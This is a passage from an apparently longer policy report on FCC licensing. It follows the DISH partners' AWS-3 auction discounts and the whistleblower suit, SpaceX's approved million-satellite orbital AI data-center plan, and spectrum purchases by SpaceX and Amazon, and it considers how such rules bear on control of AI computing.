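On May 13, 2015, Vermont National Telephone, whose subsidiary had bid in the same auction, sued DISH and its partners under the False Claims Act. The act lets a private party sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it and keep a share of any money recovered. Vermont National accused the companies of hiding some of the agreements and understandings between DISH and its partners. It sought about $10 billion, three times the discounts.

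A federal court dismissed the suit in 2021, and an appeals court revived it in 2022. Vermont National then obtained thousands of documents and questioned witnesses in 25 depositions. In March 2024 the Justice Department asked the court to end the case, arguing that the evidence was weak, that the government seemed to have lost no money, and that answering requests for documents and testimony burdened several agencies.

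The U.S. Department of Justice, under new leadership in the Trump administration, took the same position in *United States' Response to Relator's Objections* (2025). Because the two administrations agreed, a political favor to DISH is a less likely explanation. The department considered the new evidence cumulative, meaning it repeated what the companies had already told the FCC. Vermont National disagrees, but the department only had to give a reasonable argument for ending the case, not prove its view of the evidence.

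Vermont National also asked for about $129 million, a quarter of the $516 million in default payments. A magistrate judge recommended denying the request because the payments were not a remedy for fraud. Vermont National had earlier argued this itself, saying the payments resulted from a business decision open to any winning bidder. The payments were therefore the price of giving up licenses, and nobody has had to pay a penalty for misleading the FCC.

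In April 2025, the magistrate judge recommended ending the whole suit. EchoStar's *Form 10-Q* (2026), the quarterly report of DISH's parent company for the period to June 30, 2026, still lists the suit as pending.

### The licenses sold again

The FCC put the abandoned licenses up for sale again in June 2026, together with a few others. Part of the delay was unrelated to DISH. Congress let the FCC's general authority to hold auctions lapse in March 2023 and did not authorize this one until December 2024.

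The 200 licenses sold for $3.57 billion, according to the FCC's *Auction of Advanced Wireless Services (AWS-3) Licenses Closes* (2026). Fierce Network's *AWS-3 auction concludes, topping $3.5B* reports that EchoStar would have had to cover a shortfall only if the total had stayed below $2.9 billion. The government eventually received about 4 percent more than in the first auction, but phone customers went without the use of this spectrum for more than a decade.

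| Step | Dates | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Short forms to the first refusal | September 12, 2014 to August 18, 2015 | 340 days |
| First refusal to the second appeals court ruling | August 18, 2015 to June 21, 2022 | 6 years, 10 months |
| Whistleblower suit | May 13, 2015 to mid-2026, still open | More than 11 years |
| End of the first auction to end of the second | January 29, 2015 to June 23, 2026 | Almost 11 years, 5 months |

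Small businesses gained almost nothing from the second auction. Their discounts totaled $541,250, according to the FCC's *Auction 113*, compared with the $3.3 billion that Northstar and SNR had claimed in the first. By then the FCC had capped the discounts, and the licenses on offer were worth much less. Verizon spent $3.2 billion on 82 licenses, according to Fierce Network's *Verizon emerges as biggest winner in AWS-3 auction*. T-Mobile won 102 and AT&T won ten, after both had opposed the DISH partners' discounts in court.

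In Wetmachine's *So What's This "Designated Entity" Thing* (2015), the lawyer Harold Feld argued that the first auction was, by every traditional measure, the most successful ever at awarding licenses to small and minority-owned companies. If he was right, those measures were poor, because they were based on whose name was on the license rather than who would use it. The result also fits Stigler's account of regulation, since the licenses ended up with the industry's largest companies.

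### What the FCC would have found without the contracts

DISH's partners named DISH as their main investor on the first form and gave the FCC the contracts after the auction, unlike the secret nominees who bought First American for BCCI. The dispute was about what the contracts meant.

Without the companies' agreements with DISH, officials would still have had good reason to be suspicious. Two companies only days old, with no revenue, had bid $13.3 billion, and officials had their own record of every bid, including the exchange in round 238. But they would not have seen the limits on pay and borrowing, the terms for dismissing DISH as manager or the 30-day window for selling out. Because of those terms, officials found that DISH controlled the two companies and was not just a rich investor in them.

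The Federal Reserve Board had similar circumstantial evidence about First American in 1981 and approved the purchase anyway. Even without the contracts, the FCC would have been in a stronger position and could probably have refused the discounts, because an applicant has to prove that it qualifies. A refusal also costs the applicant only money, so officials can act on weaker evidence than they would need to block a purchase. If the FCC had granted the licenses and later tried to revoke them for an unauthorized transfer of control, it would have had the burden of proof and would have struggled to meet it without the contracts.

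The FCC also had help from outsiders, who could read the long applications. Eight parties, including losing bidders and nonprofit groups, asked it to refuse the discounts. It rejected six of the petitions because those parties had not taken part in the auction, but it considered the other two. Competitors could not have done the same for World Liberty's bank, because its ownership chart was confidential.

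A dishonest investor could file a harmless contract and keep the real one elsewhere, as BCCI did with its private agreements. The whistleblower suit came closest to testing whether DISH did this, and the Justice Department saw nothing important in the documents that the FCC had not already known. DISH had little reason to hide the terms, because it had taken many of them from contracts FCC staff had approved. A rule requiring applicants to file their contracts works best on investors who, like DISH, believe their arrangement is legal.

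## SpaceX and Amazon: licenses for computing and networks in orbit

The FCC also licenses satellites, and in 2026 it had to decide whether an AI company could put data centers in orbit. SpaceX applied on January 30 to launch up to one million satellites that would run AI models on solar power. Three days later it announced that it was buying xAI, according to the law firm Milbank's newsletter, *Space Business Review* (2026). The FCC approved the plan in part on November 25, 299 days after the application.

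### What the FCC granted

A satellite operator needs an FCC license because its satellites exchange radio signals with the ground. The applicant describes its orbits and frequencies and how it will avoid interfering with other users and dispose of old satellites. FCC staff check that the application is complete, publish it and invite objections.

The FCC (2026) accepted SpaceX's application for filing by public notice on February 4, five days after receiving it. Opponents had until March 6 to object, SpaceX had until March 16 to respond, and opponents could reply until March 23. The written arguments took 47 days, and the FCC took another 247 to decide.

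CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation* and EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan for Up to 1 Million Orbital Compute* (2026) describe the FCC's decision on the system, which SpaceX calls Starmind.

| SpaceX's proposal | The FCC's decision |
|---|---|
| Up to one million satellites | Approved, with deadlines running to 2040 |
| Orbits 500 to 2,000 kilometers up | Orbits 500 to 1,002 kilometers up |
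| Lasers for most communication, with radio as a backup | Radio for backup and emergency control only, at 18.8–19.3 GHz down and 28.6–29.1 GHz up |
| Permission to dispose of some satellites without burning them up in the atmosphere | Deferred |

SpaceX has weak rights to these frequencies. It must coordinate with other satellite operators that use them, cannot claim protection from their signals, and must stop any transmission that causes documented harmful interference until it fixes the problem. SpaceX can accept these limits because its satellites would send their data by laser to its Starlink internet satellites, which already have licensed radio links to the ground. A newcomer without a network like Starlink would need much more spectrum.

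The FCC's power over Starmind therefore depends on a backup radio. American law requires a license to transmit by radio but not by laser, so an operator that used only lasers might not need FCC approval. Few operators would rely on lasers alone, because they could lose a satellite whose laser link failed. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses launches, reviews satellites that no other agency licenses. In August 2025 President Trump also told the Commerce Department to propose a way of approving space activities that existing rules do not clearly cover.

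The FCC had been more cautious with Starlink. In January 2026 it allowed 7,500 more second-generation Starlink satellites, for a total of 15,000, and put off a decision on the rest. Ten months later it approved a million Starmind satellites at once, perhaps partly because Starmind needs so little spectrum, the subject the FCC knows best.

### The objections

Amazon opposed the application through its satellite internet business, Amazon Leo, which competes with Starlink. The satellite operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society also objected. Together, the critics raised concerns about interference, crowded orbits, collisions, debris and damage to astronomy. SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) opens by arguing that SpaceX needs the satellites to meet surging demand for AI computing.

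The conditions on radio use resolve most of the interference objection, since other operators keep priority. The FCC has dealt less fully with debris. It approved a narrower range of altitudes than SpaceX proposed and requires the company to report twice a year. But it has not decided what SpaceX may do with the satellites the company does not want to burn up, and a system this large would produce a great many old satellites.

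The astronomical society expects the satellites to interfere with research and change the natural night sky (Keith 2026, *Astronomers Warn SpaceX's Orbital Data Centers Could Threaten Night Sky*). It urged the FCC to consider effects on astronomy and the environment because no other licensing agency could. The FCC ruled that these effects are outside its jurisdiction, so it did not assess them (Smith 2026, *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers*).

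The FCC had long exempted most satellites from environmental review. In 2022 GAO recommended that it reexamine the exemption for very large systems, but in October 2026 the FCC voted to drop the review instead. Common Dreams' *Environmental Advocates, Astronomers Denounce FCC Approval of SpaceX's 1 Million Data Center* (2026) reports that critics also fear pollution and harm to wildlife. The FAA may still consider some of these effects when it studies the environmental effects of launch sites, but Trump's August 2025 order also told officials to eliminate or speed up those studies.

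### One license in place of several

Starmind would also let SpaceX run data centers in orbit without a utility, local zoning approval or an air permit like the one in dispute at Southaven. SpaceX told the FCC that orbital computing could ease the limits on power, land and cooling that AI companies face on Earth, EconoTimes reports.

When SpaceX announced the xAI purchase, Musk wrote that launching a million tons of satellites a year, with 100 kilowatts of computing per ton, would add 100 gigawatts of computing capacity a year. That is about 83 times the capacity of the permanent plant at Southaven.

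Engineering problems may stop the plan before any regulator does. A satellite in a vacuum can get rid of heat only by radiating it away, which takes large, heavy panels. The astrophysicist Adam Becker called the plan "a fantasy" in an interview for *FCC says SpaceX can deploy 1 million satellites for data centers* (Grantham-Philips, 2026). SpaceX has warned investors that its orbital computing plans are unproven and may never be commercially viable, according to a Reuters report cited by Satellite Today (2026). By contrast, its reply to its opponents began by promising "unprecedented computing power in orbit."

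SpaceX also needs licenses to launch its rockets. In May 2025 the FAA approved up to 25 launches a year of Starship, the company's largest rocket, from its base in Texas. If each rocket carried 60 satellites, roughly what SpaceX plans for its next Starlink model, 25 launches would put up 1,500 a year, and the first 100,000 Starmind satellites would take about 67 years to launch. SpaceX is preparing more launch sites in Florida, but it would still need permission for far more launches.

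### Deadlines that leave plenty of time

The FCC sets deadlines for launching satellites so that companies cannot hold licenses they never use. Starmind's deadlines are generous.

| Deadline | Satellites required | Average launches needed since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| November 25, 2033 | 1 | Almost none |
| November 25, 2035 | 100,000 | 137 satellites a day |
| November 25, 2038 | 500,000 | 365 a day |
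| November 25, 2040 | 1,000,000 | 684 a day |

These steps match the international schedule for large satellite systems that governments agreed on in 2019. The figures assume that SpaceX waits as long as it is allowed to and that no satellite wears out. If each satellite lasted five years, about as long as a Starlink satellite does, SpaceX would also have to replace about 550 a day to keep a million in orbit.

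Until late 2035, SpaceX can keep its authorization by operating a single satellite. It can therefore delay launching the rest until it has a model worth running at that scale or the satellites become cheap enough, and it has already been through the 299-day wait.

Amazon's first license was stricter. The company applied in July 2019, and the FCC approved the application 392 days later, on July 30, 2020, on condition that Amazon launch half of its roughly 3,200 satellites within six years. Amazon fell behind, and Space Daily's *The FCC just gave Amazon a pass on its Kuiper deadline* (2026) reports that the FCC waived the deadline over SpaceX's opposition but imposed a 20-month spectrum penalty, which Space Daily thinks will help Starlink.

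Each company had asked the FCC to be strict with the other, which fits Stigler's account of firms using regulation against their rivals, though neither got all it wanted. The waiver is also some evidence that the FCC did not simply favor Musk, since enforcing the deadline would have hurt his main American competitor in satellite internet.

The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, a Trump appointee, openly supported Starmind. Advanced Television's *FCC welcomes Musk's 1m satellite plan* (2026) reports that he welcomed the proposal in February, when the agency had just asked for comments. Opponents therefore had good reason to think that he had made up his mind before they filed. His support does not show that SpaceX received special treatment, because he favors faster satellite licensing in general.

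Four other American companies plan orbital data centers that will need FCC approval, according to Smith. None had received it by the day the FCC decided on Starmind. The FCC said it would decide on the other proposals under its regular procedures. If those companies wait much longer than SpaceX did, the licensing requirement will have given SpaceX a head start over them, even though it also delayed SpaceX.

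### What the FCC asks about owners and purpose

The application form in use in January 2026 required a company to name its officers, its directors and every stockholder with 10 percent or more of its voting stock. The company also had to disclose whether it, or anyone who controlled it, had a felony conviction. These answers are normally public. SpaceX's first Starlink application, in 2016, showed that a trust of Musk's owned 54 percent of the company and controlled 78 percent of the votes. SpaceX published no accounts at the time. World Liberty's bank application gave the public much less information.

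The form has no questions about who will use the computing, which models will run on it or whether the owner will let competitors buy any of it. SpaceX described its purpose broadly, writing that the system would serve consumers, businesses and billions of users, and would be a first step toward a "Kardashev II-level civilization," one that can use the full power of its sun. The FCC repeated this phrase in its public notice.

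The law requires the FCC to find that a license serves the public interest, a standard broad enough to cover who would control so much computing. According to EconoTimes, the agency argued in its order that Starmind could attract investment and support American leadership in AI. The conditions that CircleID and EconoTimes describe cover radio use, disposal, reports and deadlines. None of them requires SpaceX to share its computing or limits what the satellites may compute. The FCC considers astronomy outside its jurisdiction and would probably say the same about the concentration of AI.

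New rules make such questions even less likely. On July 22, 2026, the FCC (2026) adopted clear criteria for deciding when a satellite application serves the public interest, and limited closer review to exceptional circumstances. The FCC had described the planned system as a "licensing assembly line." Clear criteria help small companies that cannot afford years of argument, and leave officials less room to favor their friends. But a system that checks orbits and frequencies would not single out an applicant with an unusually strong AI model.

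### Foreign owners and Team Telecom

When a telecommunications company has a large foreign owner, the FCC often seeks advice from a committee of other agencies known as Team Telecom. The attorney general chairs it, and its members include the secretaries of defense and homeland security. The committee examines whether the owner could spy on traffic, disrupt service or obstruct law enforcement. It can raise no objection, propose conditions or advise the FCC to refuse.

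The FCC normally consults Team Telecom when a foreigner owns at least 10 percent, directly or indirectly, of a company that wants to carry international traffic or land an undersea cable. It also consults Team Telecom when a company asks to exceed the legal limits on foreign ownership. It can refer satellite applications to Team Telecom too, but does not routinely do so.

Team Telecom used to have no deadline. The American subsidiary of China Mobile, a state-owned phone company, applied in September 2011 to carry international calls, and the FCC refused in May 2019, more than seven years later. An executive order of April 2020 gave Team Telecom 120 days for its initial review and another 90 if a case needs closer study. The 120 days start only when the applicant has answered all of Team Telecom's questions.

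The 10 percent threshold would miss foreign investors as small as Leo, the Chinese company whose investment SpaceX canceled. It could also miss larger ones. xAI's investors included Abu Dhabi's MGX and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund. Press reports valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion when they merged, so xAI's shareholders received about a fifth of the combined company. A foreign fund with 10 percent of xAI would have received about 2 percent of SpaceX, too little to appear on the FCC's form.

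The merger also gave xAI the backing of a company with rockets, satellites and licenses. SpaceX was the buyer and Musk controlled both companies, so the merger did not put anyone new in control of SpaceX's licenses. Section 310(d), under which the FCC reviews transfers of control, was therefore little obstacle. An AI company can gain the use of licenses by selling itself to a company that holds them, as long as the same person controls the license holder before and after the sale.

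### SpaceX and EchoStar's spectrum

SpaceX also wants its satellites to connect directly to ordinary phones, which can use only certain bands. It applied to use two suitable bands in which EchoStar and Globalstar already held licenses, but FCC staff dismissed the applications in March 2024.

SpaceX then complained that EchoStar, the parent company of DISH, was barely using its band. In May 2025 Carr wrote to EchoStar's chairman, Charlie Ergen, that the FCC would investigate whether the company had met its obligations to build a network. EchoStar withheld interest payments to its lenders, citing the uncertainty over its licenses.

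On September 8, 2025, EchoStar agreed to sell SpaceX two groups of licenses for about $17 billion, up to half of it in SpaceX stock. SpaceX also agreed to cover about $2 billion of interest on EchoStar's debts. The FCC then ended its investigation. In November EchoStar agreed to sell SpaceX some of its AWS-3 licenses for about $2.6 billion in stock. These came from the auction that DISH entered through its two small partners, Northstar and SNR.

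The FCC has a legitimate reason to investigate unused spectrum, and AT&T benefited as well as SpaceX, since EchoStar agreed to sell it licenses for $23 billion. But the investigation pressured a reluctant seller. A company that wants someone else's license can complain that the holder isn't using it, and if the regulator agrees, the holder may decide that selling is safer than fighting. None of the other buyers had this kind of help, and both Polymarket's seller and ALLETE wanted to sell.

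EchoStar's licenses covered frequencies but not the satellites that SpaceX wanted to use them with. On September 19, 2025, SpaceX applied to launch 15,000 satellites for phone service. The FCC had approved them by December 2, 2026, Broadband Breakfast reported. SpaceX waited at most 450 days between its first agreement with EchoStar and permission for the satellites.

SpaceX has kept adding spectrum for the same service. Law360's *FCC Approves Starlink's Bid To Take Over Tristar Licenses* reports that the FCC let Starlink take over three licenses from a subsidiary of Tristar License Group.

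### Amazon and Globalstar

Amazon had the same problem, because its satellites were designed to communicate with dishes, at frequencies that ordinary phones do not use. In April 2026 it agreed to buy Globalstar, whose satellites carry emergency messages for Apple's iPhones, for about $11.6 billion. Amazon would get Globalstar's satellites, customers and frequencies, including the frequencies that SpaceX had failed to obtain in 2024.

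The deal needs the FCC's consent because it transfers control of a license holder. The companies expected to complete it in 2027, so they were planning for a wait of at least eight months. Globalstar also operates in other countries, whose governments control the use of radio on their territory.

### Buying compared with applying

| What the company did | Time |
|---|---|
| Amazon applied for its first satellites (2019) | 392 days |
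| SpaceX applied for Starmind (2026) | 299 days |
| SpaceX bought EchoStar's licenses and then had its phone satellites approved (2025–26) | At most 450 days |
| Amazon agreed to buy Globalstar (2026) | At least eight months expected |

All of these waits are longer than most of the AI leads measured so far. Unlike the CFTC in Polymarket's case, the FCC can refuse a buyer, so buying a license is not a quick way into the market. SpaceX and Amazon bought licenses because other companies already held the frequencies they wanted. An applicant can ask for permission to operate new satellites, but it ordinarily cannot get exclusive use of a band that someone else already has.

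Buying licenses also costs more than applying for them. SpaceX agreed to pay EchoStar about $19.6 billion, while an applicant for a satellite license pays only fees and legal costs. More than half of SpaceX's payment could be in its own stock. An AI company that investors value highly because of its models can buy licenses with its shares and keep its cash for chips and rockets. Smaller competitors do not have that option, even if the FCC would treat their applications the same way.

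Applying for a new license attracts more useful criticism than buying a company that already holds one. Amazon, Viasat and the astronomers could comment on Starmind's orbits and frequencies before SpaceX had built anything, and each condition applies directly to the new system. In a purchase, the FCC mostly asks whether the buyer is qualified and whether the sale would harm competition. For mobile spectrum, it looks more closely if the buyer would hold more than about a third of the suitable frequencies in an area. It has no comparable threshold for how much computing one company controls.

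SpaceX is still waiting for the FCC to decide how it may dispose of Starmind satellites, and Amazon needs the FCC's consent for Globalstar while it is still behind on its own launches. These pending decisions give the FCC leverage that it would lose if it settled everything at once, and they give both companies a reason to stay on good terms with the chairman, whatever he asks them about.
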